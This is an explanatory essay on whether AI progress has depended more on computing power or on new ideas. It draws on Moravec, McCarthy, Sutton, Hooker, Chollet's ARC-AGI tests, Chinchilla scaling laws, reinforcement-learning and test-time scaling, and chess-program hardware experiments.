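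None of this applies to tasks whose workload doesn't grow exponentially. The effort of finding edges in a picture grows in proportion to the picture's size, so a computer a million times faster can process a million times as many pictures in the same time. In his later essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allowed that the belief that hardware was already sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning" but called it "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. McCarthy had also been unsure about vision, so the two mainly disagreed about reasoning.

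No one can promise that a better algorithm exists, either. For many puzzles, every known method that always works takes exponential time in the worst case. McCarthy observed in 2007 that people often solve particular puzzles of this kind much faster, and that researchers had not worked out exactly what makes those cases easy.

### Fields limited by knowledge

Moravec's 1998 paper claimed that AI programs improved at the pace at which researchers got faster computers. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's choice of examples. According to Hanson, many researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis and the recognition of speech and handwriting because they thought processor speed limited those fields. They had chosen fields they thought were limited by how much their programs knew, and they attributed slow progress to the enormous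 amount of knowledge that people still had to type in, a task that faster processors would not speed up.

Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach intelligence by copying conscious thought. He argued that most human skill is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether acquiring those terabytes would keep pace with processor speed. Moravec didn't answer directly. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received an immense computer, but he maintained that computing power determined the rate of progress at the time.

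Moravec then built a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer, the price of computing halves every year, and full human performance takes 100 million MIPS. Their computers become fast enough in year 20. If their employer fires all but ten and buys supercomputers with the savings, the hardware is ready in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, because discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". So in his model, the hardware could be ready before the ideas are.

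In another reply, he describes hardware that he could not use well. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways to fit a robot-mapping program onto a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. Włodzisław Duch, another commentator, brought up Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second. He thought little came of it and called speed only one necessary condition.

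Hanson's distinction was sound for the methods of 1998, but new methods can change which fields benefit from more computing power. In 2007, McCarthy wrote that programs still did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Language models later did learn from text, and companies could then give a model more knowledge by training it on more text with more computation. This required both a new method and a vast supply of existing writing, and it made computing power matter in fields where it had seemed irrelevant.

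### Learning from little experience

The leading critics of recent years argue that language models lack some essential ability that more training of the same kind will not supply. They rarely claim that the computers of 1976 were fast enough.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. A system that has practised on a million similar puzzles may solve the next one and still be inefficient at learning new skills. His tests therefore use puzzles that are meant to be new to the solver. Each task in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other.

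Chollet accepts that falling computing costs drove the breakthroughs of the 2010s, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. But in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he held that large-scale pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, had "plateaued on true generalization". His foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave evidence for this: models that answered without first working through the problem still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, regardless of how much text they had trained on. Scores rose when companies built models that reason at length before they answer. This was a new idea, as Chollet says, but it also works by using more inference compute on each question.

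The foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human players. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1%, while people could solve every game.

The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% for OpenAI's model. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he forecast and brought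 forward his predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

These results do not settle whether compute or ideas made the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in training, and gives no way to separate the two. Size probably matters, since Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October, scored 2.82%. But method matters too, as ARC Prize found when it ran the same Astra network in two ways. In one, the model could keep only the notes it chose to write as it played. In the other, the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. At the highest effort, the first scored 62.7% for about $26,000 and the second scored 98.6% for about $17,000.

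The test also counts only actions in the game, so it doesn't limit how long a model can think between moves. ARC Prize estimated that the electricity for a human brain costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra learned from as little experience as people do, but it used far more energy. ARC Prize also suspects that companies' models had seen a great deal of material like its first two tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. Every game in ARC-AGI-3 had to differ from the others and from existing video games, to make it harder for models to practise on similar material.

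### World models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the missing piece is a world model, which would let a system predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. He argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching the world, and that a larger language model would only get better at predicting text, which he considers the wrong task. He thinks predicting video pixel by pixel is no better, because it wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. He wants systems to learn an abstract description of a scene and predict how that will change.

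The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has campaigned for world models made of explicit symbols, with separate entries for objects, their properties and the rules they follow. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra appeared to build such models. As it played, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, one of which recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, extended it to handle combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This resembles the combination Chollet hopes for, which The Decoder summarises as deep learning to recognise patterns and symbolic reasoning to handle structured problems.

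Astra's notes are good evidence that symbolic models help. They are much weaker evidence that a neural network can't develop such models through training, since ARC Prize describes the shorthand as Astra's own invention. Marcus pointed out that outsiders know little about how the system works. He thought the main unknown was how robust the ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

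LeCun's claim is harder to check against these games because it is mainly about large, messy worlds. A game in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells in at most 16 colours, its rules are deterministic, and nothing changes until the player acts. Someone crossing a road has none of these simplifications. Success in the games shows that a system built around a language model can work out the rules of a small, tidy world.

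### Learning that continues after training

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is an unusual member of this camp, because his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known argument for methods that exploit growing computing power. He argues that language models are the wrong method to scale. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that they learn to predict what a person would say, while an animal learns to predict what will happen by acting, seeing the result and adjusting. Sutton argued that a language model in conversation has no goal, and therefore no standard for judging its answer right or wrong.

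Patel objected that models often notice a mistake in the middle of a mathematics problem and start again. Sutton replied that, in his sense of the word, a system is surprised only if it changes as a result. He also treated mathematics as a special case, because a program can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of a physical one. Astra's score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, therefore isn't evidence against his view.

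He and his former student Khurram Javed, with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, explained the problem in more detail in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in most products those weights stay fixed while people use the model. Javed called this an algorithmic gap. Updating a whole network on one new example damages what it had already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The coding company Cursor gets around this by collecting examples from many users and training on them together, but that is little help to one person who wants to teach a single copy something specific.

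Their proposed solution has two parts. Each weight would have its own learning rate, which the system would also learn, so that most weights barely change with each new example. The system would also keep adding new units with random weights, and training would determine which ones are useful. Neither part obviously requires a faster computer, and Sutton thought computers were already fast enough to make his programme realistic.

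Astra looks like a counterexample to Sutton's claim that no AI system had learned a model of its world and then planned with it, since Astra had to discover the rules of each game before it could plan. Sutton suspected that somebody might find one. His claim about weights still stands, because Astra kept what it learned in notes and stored reasoning. *PotARCin* (2026), a paper on the first ARC test, specifies that "skill acquisition" in these tests means working out a rule within one task, as opposed to continual learning. Good notes may be enough for many jobs, but they seem less likely to be enough for Javed's example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. These people cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

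Sutton and Javed are also counting on better hardware. Their goal is a network with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. Javed said this is impossible with current technology because the memory alone would probably use more than 20 watts. They expect to need another five to ten years of progress in chips, which Sutton estimated would bring a hundredfold improvement.

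## The case that computing power decides which ideas succeed

Sutton's hope for much better chips fits his general view of research. He thinks ideas matter, but the lasting ones keep improving as computers get faster. If he is right, Moravec and McCarthy were each partly right. AI needed ideas, as McCarthy said, but computing power did a lot to determine which ideas turned out to be good.

### Search and learning

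In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described the same sequence in several fields over seventy years of AI. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into programs, which was satisfying and helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and a method that used more computation overtook their programs.

One of Sutton's examples is a speech-recognition competition that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which work out the most probable words from statistics about sounds. The statistical programs did much more computation, and they won. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learned their own features later did better. Sutton gives similar examples from chess and Go.

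He thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if their computers will never improve. Suppose computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, the rate Moravec used in 1976. At the end of a three-year project, the same money buys only four times as much computation, which may not be enough to make a general method competitive. After fifteen years it buys a thousand times as much, while a programmer's knowledge of phonetics grows far more slowly.

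Sutton recommends two general methods, search and learning. Search tries many possibilities and keeps the best, while learning adjusts a program to fit its experience. He believes both can use almost any amount of computation, but extra speed adds very little depth to an exhaustive search without learning. AlphaGo combined the two methods. It learned which moves were worth examining and how good a position was, so its search had far fewer lines to follow and benefited much more from extra computation.

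The essay also relies on successes that Sutton chose. A fair test would count the projects that bet on faster machines and gained little, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project. Both methods also need a way to tell good results from bad. The rules of Go determine who has won, but *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that a company has to define good work and find a way to measure it before a program can learn to produce it.

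### Where the human design went

Within a week, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human design was still present but had moved elsewhere. His main example was the convolutional neural network, then the standard design for labelling images. It applies one small detector at every position in the picture, because its designers knew that an object's position doesn't change what it is. A detector for a patch of three by three pixels needs nine weights. Learning a separate detector for each position in a million-pixel image would require nine million weights, and each detector would need its own examples. Brooks thought that a network that had to learn from scratch that position doesn't matter would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

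Brooks also pointed out that people label the training images, choose the network's structure, decide how to train it and design special chips to run it. Even with this work, networks lacked some useful knowledge. One mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks wanted researchers to count all the resources a solution uses, including human effort and electricity. He noted that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a brain.

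Brooks was right that human effort should be counted. But some kinds of design are useful for many more problems than others. Knowledge of the vocal tract helps only with speech, whereas the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also works for images and sound. Transformers have less built-in knowledge about images than convolutional networks do, but have matched or beaten them when trained on enough images. Sutton would have predicted this, though people had to invent the transformer first.

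### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, doubted that the winning ideas had always been the best ones. She used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change each weight to reduce an error, by 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989, researchers had combined it with convolutional networks. Yet most of the field took about three decades to accept deep networks, which have many layers, as a promising direction. Hooker blames much of the delay on computers that were poorly suited to neural networks.

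Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables requires a billion multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. The ordinary processors of the time, known as CPUs, were good at carrying out varied instructions one after another but lost much time moving numbers to and from memory. GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games, could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

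LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages of AI until the mid-1990s, were also well suited to logic and awkward for neural networks. According to Hooker, several of the special machines of the 1980s favoured logic too, including the Connection Machine, which later gave Moravec much trouble.

All this makes it hard to separate hardware from ideas. MIPS measures computing power as a single quantity, but a machine can be fast for one method and far too slow for another. Whether the computers of 1990 were fast enough therefore depends on the program they were meant to run. Companies also build ideas into hardware. Once neural networks had become profitable, companies designed chips to multiply large tables of numbers, which made neural networks even cheaper to run and put other methods at a greater disadvantage.

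Capsule networks are an example of how hardware can affect a new idea. Their inventors wanted them to capture how the parts of an object fit together, which convolutional networks do poorly. The networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but performed far worse on GPUs and Google's TPUs. Hooker did not claim that capsule networks would otherwise have won, and she acknowledged that it is hard to know what different hardware would have changed. The same difficulty applies to her main example, because the neural networks of 1990 lacked large collections of labelled images and some later training techniques as well as GPUs. A GPU alone might have shortened the delay by much less than three decades.

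When Hooker wrote, a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two or three years to develop, so manufacturers preferred to design for methods that already had customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps rather than writing it word by word. But researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which helps create a market for those chips.

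Sutton would probably count the ability to use cheap parallel hardware as a merit in a method, while Hooker sees a good deal of luck in it. Who is right makes little difference to a company deciding what to train next year, but it matters more to someone wondering whether an abandoned method deserves another try on a different machine.

### How scaling laws work

Sutton's advice is useful only if researchers can tell how much a method gains from more computation. They try to measure this with scaling laws, which predict a model's loss. For a language model, loss measures how badly it guesses the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln(*p*), which is zero when *p* is 1. Researchers average this loss over a large amount of text.

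Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Training takes about 6ND operations, because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out the correction.

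Their published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the paper and repeated the fit. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that the resulting formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods had pointed to about 20. The corrected formula also gives about 20:

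L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so the compute is 6 × N × 20N = 120N². A compute budget of 10²³ FLOP therefore gives N ≈ 29 billion parameters and D ≈ 580 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.111 + 0.104 = 2.032. Because compute grows with the square of N, a hundred times the compute allows ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

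| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Amount above the minimum, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 2.306 | 0.488 |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 580 billion | 2.032 | 0.215 |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.912 | 0.095 |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.859 | 0.042 |

The last column is the part of the loss that better training can remove. Around the middle of the table, halving it takes about fifty times as much compute. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so that increase takes roughly two and a half years. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* emphasizes how little each increase in compute lowers the loss, but also points out that GPT-3's text was clearly better than GPT-2's.

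A good way to divide a computing budget between model size and training data is itself an idea. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier recommended using a tenfold increase in computing mostly for size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They attributed part of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the results of shorter training runs. Those estimates came from measurements taken partway through longer runs, which made the shorter runs look worse than they would have been.

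To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, but did better on a wide range of tests. By the corrected formula, half that compute would have been enough to match Gopher's loss if it had been divided well between parameters and tokens.

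*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives why the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays close to 20 at every scale: the two exponents are nearly equal. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. A company also pays each time someone uses the model, so it may prefer to train a smaller one on far more text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that make several attempts at each question.

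### What a lower loss does not establish

A scaling law predicts a model's average error in guessing text, but not which abilities the model will have. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish the claim that error falls predictably with compute from the claim that new abilities appear as error falls. They consider only the first claim testable, because people who expect new abilities do not say which ones will appear, or when.

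A smooth improvement in a model can look sudden. Suppose a calculation has a hundred steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish correctly about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. A small change in the average error can therefore make an unreliable tool reliable, but only on tasks with many steps that must all be right. If the model lacks a fact that the task requires, the same improvement may not help.

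*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions of loss became less accurate the further they extrapolated. A modified version in *Skaling* (2026) usually extrapolated better, so researchers have not settled on the right form. The lower rows of the table above deserve some caution because they go well beyond the experiments behind the formula.

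The constants also depend on the method and the data. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), diffusion models need 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule prescribes, and correspondingly smaller models. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study in which better text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. A method may not scale at all without other ideas to support it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists several requirements, including a stable training procedure and data in which there are always harder and rarer things left to learn. Its author thinks large-scale training became practical only with Adam, which adapts the size of each weight's adjustments, because simpler procedures failed.

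### Hooker on the limits of scaling

Hooker has since become a prominent critic of the belief that bigger models are always better. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she opposed laws that single out AI models by their training compute, partly because nobody could reliably predict what a given amount of compute would produce. She noted that Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years.

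Comparing models by parameter count exaggerates the difference, though. Llama 3 8B has about a twenty-second as many parameters as Falcon, but it trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND rule it used about a fifth of the compute. That is still a large reduction, and Hooker attributes reductions of this kind to better data and training techniques. Scores on a public leaderboard can also rise because developers train on similar questions.

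Hooker's deeper argument is that each network design has a ceiling on what scaling can achieve. Training reduces the average error, so a network learns common patterns quickly and rare ones slowly, and a bigger model mostly adds knowledge of rare cases. She considers this an inefficient way to learn them and thinks the next big gain in efficiency will probably need a new design. If so, a scaling law fitted to transformers may not apply to whatever replaces them, just as nobody could have predicted the progress of convolutional networks from earlier methods.

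By 2026, Hooker had raised $50 million for Adaption Labs, a company trying to build models that adapt as people use them. She told Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, that most laboratories would not quadruple the size of their models each year, "mainly because we're seeing saturation in the architecture". She has a commercial interest in that view, and the computation that goes into a model can keep growing even if its size levels off. She does not dismiss computing power, but argues that a unit of compute now achieves far more when a model is answering a question than in pretraining.

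### Scaling reinforcement learning

Since about 2024, companies have used much more compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 chip-hours for this, which was 3.75% of the compute for its pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1.

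These figures come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who then ran more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments to find out what the extra compute achieves. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It can't exceed 100%, so they fitted a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

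The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. Consider two hypothetical methods that both start at 20% and have a steepness of 1. The quick method has a midpoint of 1,000 chip-hours and a ceiling of 50%, while the slow method has a midpoint of 4,000 and a ceiling of 60%. After 2,000 chip-hours, the quick method leads 40% to 33%. After 32,000, the slow method leads 56% to 49%. A laboratory that had only enough compute for the short test, and looked only at the scores, would have picked the wrong method.

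Khatri and colleagues found real methods that changed places in this way and presented this as a case of Sutton's bitter lesson. They also showed that the ceiling can be estimated from the early part of a run. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000. Some apparently minor details changed the ceiling considerably. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Changing the order of the training problems mostly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling.

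Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the reliability of such predictions depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether this training teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it use its existing ones more consistently. They compared how often the model succeeded on a single attempt with how often it succeeded at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. Training can raise the score on one attempt but lower it on many if it suppresses a rare approach that works. This was the pattern they saw most often. One model used an average of 3.24 different approaches per question before the training and 2.66 after it.

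In other cases the model became able to solve more problems. On a planning task called BoxNet, success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from 16 samples from the original model. Some of those approaches might have appeared in a larger sample, so this is only weak evidence that the training created them.

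### Longer reasoning at run time

A finished model can also use more inference compute on each question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to do this: reasoning for longer, producing several complete answers and choosing between them, and searching among partial solutions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tested a very simple method, in which software stopped a model from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait" to prompt it to continue. The model's scores rose as it used more compute.

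The gains shrink, however. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters on 60 competition mathematics problems:

| Limit on reasoning (tokens) | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 6,000 | 50.2% |

Going from 2,000 to 4,000 reasoning tokens added 8.7 percentage points, and the next 2,000 added 3.7. With still more reasoning, a model can switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking.

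More attempts help only if something can recognise the right one. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in twenty. A program that can check the answers turns this into an 88% success rate. Without a checker, the twenty answers can be put to a vote, but if the model usually makes the same mistake, the vote will pick that mistake. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes that longer reasoning works best when it produces varied attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them.

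A company pays for training once but for reasoning every time someone asks a question. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found little evidence that larger models in the family it studied needed fewer tokens to reach an answer. Each token costs more in a larger model, so switching to one to save on reasoning would probably have made answers more expensive.

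## Did abilities arrive when the hardware did?

If slow computers held AI back, new abilities should have appeared soon after researchers got machines fast enough for them. Moravec believed this happened in the 1990s. His claim is hard to test because hardware, data, funding and methods mostly improved together. The most useful evidence comes from cases where one changed while the others stayed nearly the same.

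### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec estimated that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. Yet a typical AI program still had only about 1 MIPS to run on.

| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 or PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
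| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

*Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) reports that AI laboratories got cheaper and more numerous computers instead of faster ones, while weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers. An hour on a supercomputer cost at least $500, but a robot's computer could at best replace a driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour. Many AI researchers also thought 1 MIPS was enough for any human skill, given the right program.

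After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. Around the time microprocessors reached 100 MIPS, experimental robots began to map office buildings and navigate corridors for days at a time without a mistake. Driverless vehicles crossed whole countries with little human help.

Most of this history relies on Moravec's own account, and he had been arguing for faster machines since the 1970s. McCarthy's 1976 notes support that account for one laboratory, because McCarthy rejected Moravec's conclusion but assumed the same PDP-10 and KL-10 computers. A few groups had special parallel machines by the 1980s, so not everyone was limited to 1 MIPS.

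Slow progress could also have partly caused the hardware stall. By Moravec's own account, AI laboratories fell behind because early results had disappointed the people who paid for the computers. The poor hardware may then have led to more poor results.

Methods improved in the 1990s along with computer speed. In 1992 Moravec's group found ways to cut the computation for three-dimensional maps a hundredfold, which helped as much as going from 1 to 100 MIPS. By 2003 a 1,000 MIPS computer could add about one camera view a second to such a map. The same computer would have needed up to 100 seconds per view with the old method, and a 1 MIPS computer would have needed about a quarter of an hour even with the new one. Sensors improved too. Robots that navigated by sonar were too unreliable to sell, but a $5,000 laser scanner from the German company Sick did much to fix that in the early 2000s.

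One of Moravec's examples counts somewhat against him. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a mathematical conjecture that people had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer. A 1 MIPS machine with enough memory would have needed nearly five years, but a 1990 supercomputer, at a billion operations a second, could have done it in about two days. Hardware fast enough for this proof therefore existed years earlier, for anyone who had the program and could get the machine time.

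### Chess ratings and positions searched

Chess is the main exception in Moravec's history. Good chess programs brought computer makers so much publicity that companies such as IBM, Control Data, Cray and Intel sponsored them from 1960 onward. The programs improved fairly steadily during decades when robots hardly improved. This contrast supports Moravec's argument better than the robots' slow progress alone does, although chess programmers also had a known method and a clear measure of success.

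That measure is the Elo rating. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected share of the points is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points raises that to 91%. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500, and Kasparov's highest was 2851, according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

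In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs isolated the effect of speed by having his chess program Belle play against copies of itself that searched to different depths. Each extra half-move (a move by one player) added about 200 rating points and took about six times the computation, so a computer ten times as fast could search about 1.3 half-moves deeper and gain about 260 points. A follow-up experiment found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven.

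Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found almost the same number in historical data. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Belle's programmer.) They compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions each examined per second. A tenfold increase in positions per second was associated with 242 more rating points.

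Better software probably accounts for some of the improvement, although the agreement, taken literally, would attribute all of it to speed. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) noticed the same problem in an earlier comparison, which covered 1978 to 1989, and found it implausible that software had contributed nothing. On equal hardware, the chess program Rybka 4.1 rated about 200 points higher than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. Extra speed was probably worth less than 260 points once programs passed a rating of about 2000, with better software making up the difference.

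In 1990, chess programmers disagreed about whether deeper search was enough. Hans Berliner and colleagues, who had built the HiTech chess machine, wrote that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues predicted that their own machine, Deep Thought, would reach a rating of 3400 if it could search 14 or 15 half-moves ahead. Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers. Deep Thought was later developed into Deep Blue, and Regan judges that Deep Blue's strength fell between the two predictions.

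Deep Blue had 480 special chess chips, each able to examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. But in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999) called speed "secondary", though still important. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002) credited the victory to the chips and their parallel operation, but also to three things that depended on programmers' choices: a deeper search of promising lines, a complex formula for judging positions, and a database of grandmaster games.

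Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov show that a single famous result can settle little. According to the *BYTE* article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, the machine examined 100 million positions a second when it lost in 1996. It examined about 200 million when it won in 1997. By the historical figure, doubling the speed adds only about 73 rating points. Regan rated the machine by the quality of its individual moves and got 2915 for the match it lost and 2850 for the match it won, each with a margin of about 200 points. Any improvement between the matches is too small to detect in six games.

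### Exchanging old and new programs

A more direct test is to run a new program on an old machine, or an old program on a new one. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, simulated the first by limiting how many positions the strong modern chess program Stockfish 8 could examine, then used benchmarks to work out which old computer would have been that slow.

Stockfish played at 2850, Kasparov's level, with only 68 MIPS. An Intel 486 personal computer from 1994 supplied 70 MIPS, so a home computer could have played like a world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. Moravec's figure for matching Deep Blue with 1990s software was 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times the 68 MIPS Stockfish used.

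This is the clearest known case of hardware overhang, but it has limits. Hippke did not reduce the program's memory to what a 1994 machine would have had. More importantly, programmers now tune the weights a chess program uses to evaluate positions by running huge numbers of test games, and a single 486 could have run only a tiny fraction of them. So the hardware of 1994 was fast enough to run such a program but may not have been fast enough to develop it. The gap between the computing needed to run a program and to develop it is even wider for programs that evaluate positions with a neural network. Hippke found that one of these, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice Stockfish's computation to reach a rating of 3000 on a slow machine, and its training required far more computing than playing a game does.

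The reverse experiment matched Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on modern hardware. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in the first attempt, so the result couldn't show how much stronger it was. In a later match of 1,911 games, Rebel drew 18 games and won none. The new computer was about 200 times faster than Rebel's original one and raised Rebel's rating by about 270 points. This closed about 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on its old computer and Stockfish on a modern one.

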